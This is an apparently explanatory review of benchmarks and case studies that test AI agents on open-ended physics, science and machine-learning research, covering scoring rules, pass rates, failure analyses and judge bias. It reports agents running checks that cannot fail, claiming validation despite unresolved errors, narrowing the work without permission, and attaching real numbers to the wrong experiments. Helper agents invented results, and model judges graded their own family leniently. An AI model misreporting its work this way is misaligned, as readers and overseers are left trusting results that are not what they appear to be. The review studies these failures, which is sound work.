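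The ends of the chain cause another difficulty. As with the Ising model, physicists find the critical setting from the point where the curves for different sizes cross. Each curve shows the order in the middle of a chain of length L, multiplied by a factor that depends on L. For a chain with open ends, the right factor is sin(π/(L+2))^(−1/8). The more familiar factor, L^(1/8), doesn't account for the ends. Between 7 and 11 sites, the right factor grows by about 4.6% and the familiar one by about 5.8%, and this difference is enough to move the crossing. GPT-6 Astra failed all three attempts at this project. According to You and colleagues, it got the effect of the open ends wrong, never calibrated the apparatus and took more measurements than a real experiment could.

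### How an attempt is scored

A verifier first checks the numbers. A model judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, then applies a rubric to the paper, code and logs. Some criteria in the rubric are "blockers", which an attempt must meet to count at all. Each of the others earns a mark s of 0, 1 or 2 and has a weight w from 1 to 10. If the numbers and all the blockers pass, the score is

S = 100 × Σ wᵢsᵢ / (2 Σ wᵢ),

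and otherwise it is 0.

In the strontium project, the weighted criteria include extrapolation to long chains (weight 8), model construction (8), literature synthesis (5) and choice of sources (2). Considering only these four criteria, suppose an agent earns marks of 2, 1, 2 and 0. The weighted sum is 16 + 8 + 10 + 0 = 34 out of a possible 46, so S is about 74. If the critical setting falls outside the tolerance, or the paper shows a misunderstanding of the class of transition (a blocker), S is 0 regardless of the other marks.

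An attempt passes if it gets through the verifier and every blocker. You et al. ran 22 models three times on each task. Nine of the models are shown here.

| Model | Numbers correct | Passed | Tasks passed at least once in three | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.8% | 27.4% | 44.6% | $26.95 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 39.3% | 23.2% | 30.4% | $26.91 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.3% | 19.6% | 30.4% | $5.33 |
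| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.0% | 11.3% | 21.4% | $32.63 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 20.2% | 9.5% | 17.9% | $56.77 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 31.5% | 8.3% | 17.9% | $8.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 7.1% | 12.5% | $10.35 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 15.5% | 6.5% | 12.5% | $9.60 |
| Grok 4.7 | 16.7% | 4.2% | 10.7% | $12.19 |

Claude Opus 5.5 passed 46 of its 168 attempts. Its lead over GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol could be chance, because three attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. The difference between generations is much clearer. Opus 5.5 passed nearly three times as often as Opus 5, and GPT-6 Astra passed more than three times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. Models released since this test may well do better still.

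Even when the numbers were right, the blockers stopped 40% of Opus 5.5's attempts and about three-quarters of Gemini 4 Argon's. The weights mattered much less, since Opus 5.5's average of 26.0 points over all its attempts, including the zeros, works out to about 95 points per passing attempt.

### Why GPT-6 Astra failed

The contributors and a team of physicists read the logs of 168 attempts by GPT-6 Astra, run at a slightly lower effort setting than in the table. They labelled the causes of the 143 failures, often assigning several to one attempt. Loose reasoning appeared in 48% of the failures, poor expert intuition in 34%, weak use of the literature in 27% and departures from the instructions in 26%. Physics mistakes were not among the main causes.

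Loose reasoning typically took the form of a check that could not fail. In a chemical physics project, the agent tested its results with the same model that had produced them. In a project on how polymers scatter radiation, the agent kept an incorrect sign rule and adjusted other parameters around it, then claimed to have validated the model, although it had recorded the unresolved problem in its appendix. A cosmology program returned a precise distance scale even for data that contained no signal.

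The agents showed poor intuition when they misjudged what matters in practice. One agent listed the sources of error in an experiment with highly excited atoms but left out the atoms' decay, which a specialist would have considered at once. In a soldering project, the agent's risk estimates barely changed with excess solder, though this makes short circuits more likely.

These labels depend partly on hindsight, because the people who assigned them knew how the project had turned out. A contributor who spent months finding the dominant source of error may label a first guess as poor intuition when a colleague would find it reasonable. But the circular checks are faults by any standard, and they were in the most common category.

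The same review found nine attempts that should have passed. Eight had failed because of flaws in the task, such as unclear instructions or too strict a tolerance, and one because the judge made a mistake. Correcting them raised GPT-6 Astra's total from 25 passes (14.9%) to 34 (20.2%). This is a much smaller problem than the faulty grading in the fixed-answer physics tests, but it still changed the pass rate by about a third. You et al. repaired the tasks and reran or regraded the affected attempts, and the published figure for this setting is now 19.6%. They read only GPT-6 Astra's logs this closely, so other models' results may contain undetected wrongful failures.

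They also had the judge grade the physicists' own papers or manuscripts for 33 tasks. These averaged 96.2% on the weighted criteria, so the rubrics are not generally too hard for people to meet. But the physicists' material failed a blocker in three tasks. In one of those, on optical tweezers, reviewers also found GPT-6 Astra's failure unfair.

### *Into the Unknown*: 15 directions nobody had pursued

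Lee and colleagues worked with ten scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US national laboratories. The scientists chose 15 of their own computational papers, in fields such as plasma physics, quantum computing and materials science, and proposed an unpublished follow-up to each. In one, the agent has to find a better way to choose the next measurement in an automated experiment. About half are exploratory questions, such as how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output becomes useless. For these, the agent has to decide which experiment would answer the question.

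The agents worked under generous conditions. They received the original paper with its code and data, web access, and the computing power the scientists thought necessary. They had no time limit, and the harness restarted an agent up to five times if it stopped before finishing. The agents also received written criteria covering everything required for success.

A submission has to meet three conditions. Integrity means the paper matches the recorded work, for instance that every number can be traced to a log. Completeness means the paper, code and records contain everything the instructions require. Sufficiency means the research achieves what the scientist asked for. GPT-6 Astra graded each submission four times, and a submission passed a criterion if it did so in at least three of the four gradings.

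The strict rule requires all of a condition's criteria to pass, while a more lenient rule requires at least 90% of them to pass. With 18 integrity criteria, a typical number, the lenient rule allows one failure (17/18 is 94%) but not two (16/18 is 89%).

Nine agents each wrote 15 papers. None of the 135 papers met all three conditions under the strict rule, and 114 failed on integrity. The last four columns of the table give the number of papers out of each agent's 15.

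| Agent | Integrity criteria passed | Integrity, strict | Integrity, 90% | Completeness, 90% | Sufficiency, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 11 | 13 | 8 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 6 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 4 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Opus 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 | 54–65% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

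The zero under the strict rule is less informative than it looks. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed the judgments, and its totals imply about 79 criteria per paper, about 61 of them outside integrity. GPT-6 Astra passed 83.6% of the criteria outside integrity. If the criteria were independent, its chance of passing all 61 would be about one in 50,000, and it would need a pass rate of nearly 99% to have an even chance. Failures tend to cluster, so the real odds are better, but the strict rule would still give zero to agents far better than these. The 90% columns compare the agents more fairly.

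Some failures also had little to do with the science. In 128 submissions, required files or records, such as a dated plan written before the final experiments, were missing or inadequate. The judge found that 83 submissions missed the scientific targets, and another 52 failed only for other reasons. A working scientist might fail some of the record-keeping criteria too. Nobody can check this the way FrontierPhysics did, because no human papers exist on these research directions.

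Lee and colleagues also read the logs of 64 submissions. In 58 of them the agent accepted its own checks too easily, in 34 it noticed a shortfall but carried on instead of trying another approach, and in 21 it reduced the scope of the work without permission. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four families of functions at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program to confirm that all the runs had finished, but the program used the same incomplete schedule and so reported 41 of 41 complete. The physicists found the same kind of circular check in FrontierPhysics.

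Giving an agent more time does not seem to help, since among papers by the same agent, the researchers found that those that took longer were no better.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

Of the 114 papers that failed on integrity, 90 described something different from what the code did, and 85 contained numbers that contradicted the records. However, Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that the agents had seldom invented results.

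They took 256 numbers from 18 of the papers and tried to trace each one to the agent's files. They could trace 158, another 45 turned out to be settings or other values that weren't results, and the remaining 53 were unsupported. Of those 53, 47 did appear in the files, but as the result of a different experiment, run or measure. One agent reported a standard deviation as an average error, and another reported a value for its new method that belonged to the method it was supposed to beat. A quantum-computing paper reported that the number of operations had grown by a factor of 1.57, but the only match in the files was the time one step had taken, 1.57 seconds.

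The remaining six numbers had no source in the files, though an agent could have calculated them without saving the results. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, the researchers estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers are real values in the wrong place.

A simple search for a number in the files misses this kind of error, and in these samples it accepted 87–95% of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore wrote a program that also compares the words around a number with the labels in the files. One paper stated that an entropy rises to 0.8749 bits, and the program found 0.87487 under a label containing "entropy" and "bits". It then searched for ten nearby false values, such as 0.8747 and 0.8751, and certified the claim because none of them matched as well as the stated value. Another paper gave 0.1000 as the result for an encoder. That value occurs 24 times in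 the agent's files, but the best match was a configuration setting, so the program did not certify it.

People agreed with 78 of the program's 85 certificates, but the program did not certify many sound numbers. In the final test sample, 19 of the 31 uncertified results were traceable, so a missing certificate is not evidence of an error.

The program certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers, though it could check only four of those papers, and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's. It certified only 14% in Claude Opus 5.5's, about the same as for the weakest agents, although the judge had given Opus 5.5 high marks for integrity. Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesize that the judge checked only the headline results, since just two or three criteria per paper concern tracing numbers.

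A misplaced number misleads readers as much as an invented one, but it should be easier to prevent. If software copied each value straight from a labelled results file into the paper, an agent would have fewer chances to attach it to the wrong experiment.

### Judges that also compete

GPT-6 Astra was the judge in *Into the Unknown* and also had the best scores. GPT-5.6 Sol judges FrontierPhysics and also competes in it. A model might favour papers written in its own style or by other models from the same company.

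To test this, You and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade attempts from their first round. It passed 26 of GPT-6 Astra's attempts, compared with 25 for the usual GPT judge, and 44 of its own, compared with 37. The judge's verdict affects the result only for attempts with correct numbers. Of the 67 such attempts by Opus 5.5, the Claude judge alone passed eight and the GPT judge alone passed one.

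You et al. describe the Claude judge as lenient towards Claude models. That is plausible, but a GPT judge that was too harsh on Claude models would produce the same figures. Physicists would have to grade the nine disputed attempts to settle which explanation is right. The published ranking uses the GPT judge, so leniency by a Claude judge can't explain why Opus 5.5 came first.

*Into the Unknown* reports similar evidence. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers for integrity. Opus 5.5 passed 12 of them, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six.

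| Agents from | Papers regraded | Criteria failed, GPT-6 Astra as judge | Criteria failed, Claude Opus 5.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 13 | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Developers of open-weight models | 9 | 27.6% | 23.9% |

The Claude judge was more lenient than the other judge with every group, and most lenient with Anthropic's agents, but the difference in leniency between groups was not statistically significant. Both judges ranked OpenAI's agents first, so a judge favoring its own model family can't fully explain GPT-6 Astra's lead. The choice of judge affects how many papers pass much more than it affects the order of the groups.

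Even the result that no paper met all three conditions may depend on the judge. Lee and colleagues had Opus 5.5 grade 52 of the papers four times each. For one paper, its four verdicts on whether the paper met all the conditions differed, so at least one must have been a pass. The researchers chose GPT-6 Astra as the judge because its verdicts on whole papers were more consistent, but that doesn't show the verdicts were correct.

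They also compared the judge with the scientists who wrote the original papers, each of whom read three anonymous follow-ups and wrote down what was wrong with them. The rubrics had a matching criterion for all 41 of their remarks on whether a paper had achieved its aim, and the judge agreed with every one. The rubrics covered 94% of the weaknesses the scientists would raise as reviewers, and the judge agreed with 83% of those. For remarks on scientific quality and impact, coverage fell to 75% and agreement to 64%. One scientist complained that the papers did not tell a story, which is hard to turn into a criterion.

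This check starts from the experts' criticisms, so it shows that the judge finds real faults but hardly tests whether it also reports faults that aren't there. A judge that marked every criterion as failed would agree with nearly all the criticisms. The three follow-ups came from Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so no scientist in the study reviewed the papers that GPT-6 Astra both wrote and judged.

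### Is it the field or the openness?

Agents may do badly on these projects because physics and chemistry are less familiar to them than machine learning, or because the projects leave so much undecided. *ASI-Bench* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) varies the guidance while keeping the field the same. It has 60 research projects in 11 fields, from astronomy to medicine, each in four versions that differ in guidance but have the same data, required outputs and scoring.

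In one project, which comes in four versions, the agent has to predict how a two-dimensional system changes over time. The most detailed version gives the governing equation, its numerical form and the steps for solving it. The second gives only the type of equation and suitable numerical approaches. In the third, the agent gets observations and an aim and has to work out the equation. The last version adds plausible but irrelevant information.

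| What the agent receives | Average of 18 combinations of model and harness | GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort |
|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 50.9 | 71.8 |
| Method only | 29.1 | 49.6 |
| Aim and data | 26.6 | 51.6 |
| Aim, data and irrelevant information | 27.0 | 50.4 |

Nearly all of the drop comes from removing the step-by-step procedure, and removing the method as well lowers the score by only another 2.5 points. Zhou and colleagues conclude that agents can choose a method about as well as they can use one suggested to them, but have trouble turning it into a working procedure. Similarly, the FrontierPhysics reviewers seldom found that an agent lacked the relevant knowledge.

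The full procedure may also give details that the scoring program depends on, such as a convention or a grid size. An agent without the procedure could then lose points for a different but sound choice, as happened in SciCode, and part of the drop in score would not reflect a lack of ability. Raising the reasoning effort of GPT-5.6 Sol did not close the gap, adding nine points with the full procedure and nearly 11 with only the aim and data.

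The July 2026 case studies by Kirgis and colleagues were also open-ended, but they were in machine learning, where an agent should perform best. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data has met data unlike its training examples. The agent, Claude Opus 4.8, did the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments on rented processors. The researchers who had set the questions rejected both of its papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

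In both runs, the agent started with sensible ideas, similar to those the researchers had first tried, but dropped them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. In the personas project, it had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other, it tried a few signals that might reveal unfamiliar data, found that none worked and argued that no such signal existed. The agent also had a copy of itself review each draft. These reviews never recommended acceptance and raised many of the problems that the researchers later named, but the agent mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims. Both runs ended with more than half of the $3,000 in model credits unspent.

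Kirgis and colleagues repeated the project on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex to check whether the harness had caused the earlier failures. This agent spent its whole budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing. It found a better dataset but otherwise failed in much the same ways.

Two projects are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the questions, which may have made them harder to please. Newer models have since overtaken both of the models tested. Even so, agents gave up too soon on promising approaches and failed to act on unfavorable results in machine learning as well as in *Into the Unknown*, so these failures can occur even in a familiar field. An unfamiliar field probably adds to the difficulty, because an agent in physics also needs practical knowledge,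 such as which source of error usually dominates. Measuring how much it adds would require equally open-ended projects in both fields with the same graders.

In the case studies, Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agent had misrepresented its experiments in the final papers. Its helper agents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent had been told to double-check their work and caught every case. In *Into the Unknown*, by contrast, all 15 papers by the same model, Opus 4.8, failed on integrity. The two checks were too different to compare directly, but instructions to verify results may prevent some of these errors.

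### Why the same models win on REE

Claude Opus 5.5 beat the expert solution on 86 of 100 REE problems, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so on 81. On FrontierPhysics, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 27.4% of its attempts and GPT-6.1 Sol passed 19.6%. The two tests differ in at least four ways.

| | REE | FrontierPhysics | *Into the Unknown* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | a better score than an expert's program | the physicist's own values, which the agent can't see | a scientist's conditions for a question nobody has answered |
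| Guidance | a working program and a score for every change | a brief without a method | a direction, the original paper with its code and data, and all the conditions |
| Grading rule | any improvement on the expert's score wins | every numerical test and every blocker must pass | every criterion must pass, about 79 on average |
| Paper | not part of the score | required and graded | required and graded |

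The target probably matters most, because it determines whether the agent can find its own mistakes. In REE, a wrong sign would usually lower the score on the development data, and the agent would look for the cause. In the FrontierPhysics project on polymers, no score dropped when the agent chose the wrong sign rule, so it adjusted other parameters until the result looked right. An agent that trusts its own checks too easily can still do well when an outside score keeps correcting it.

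The guidance in REE also removes the step that was hardest for agents in ASI-Bench, which was turning a method into a working procedure. The starter program already does this, and the agent only has to improve that program.

The same piece of work can pass under one grading rule and fail under another. In the *Into the Unknown* project on choosing measurements, a new strategy earns the top rating only if it matches the final accuracy of two existing strategies with at most half the measurements, on at least four of five test functions. A strategy that needed 70% of the measurements would be a clear improvement and would win under REE's rule, but it would fail here under the strict rule, which counts only the top rating as a pass.

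The effect of the paper is easier to estimate. If FrontierPhysics checked only the numbers, Opus 5.5 would pass 45.8% of attempts. The blockers, many of which concern the paper, therefore account for about 18 points of the difference from REE. Differences in the target, the guidance, the strictness of the numerical tests and the difficulty of the projects would have to explain the remaining 40 points.

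Researchers could separate these causes by changing one at a time, for example by giving agents REE problems without the development score. *Into the Unknown* already contains part of such an experiment, because some of its directions have a known measure to improve and others are exploratory. Lee and colleagues could compare agents' scores on the two groups to estimate how much agents depend on having something to measure.
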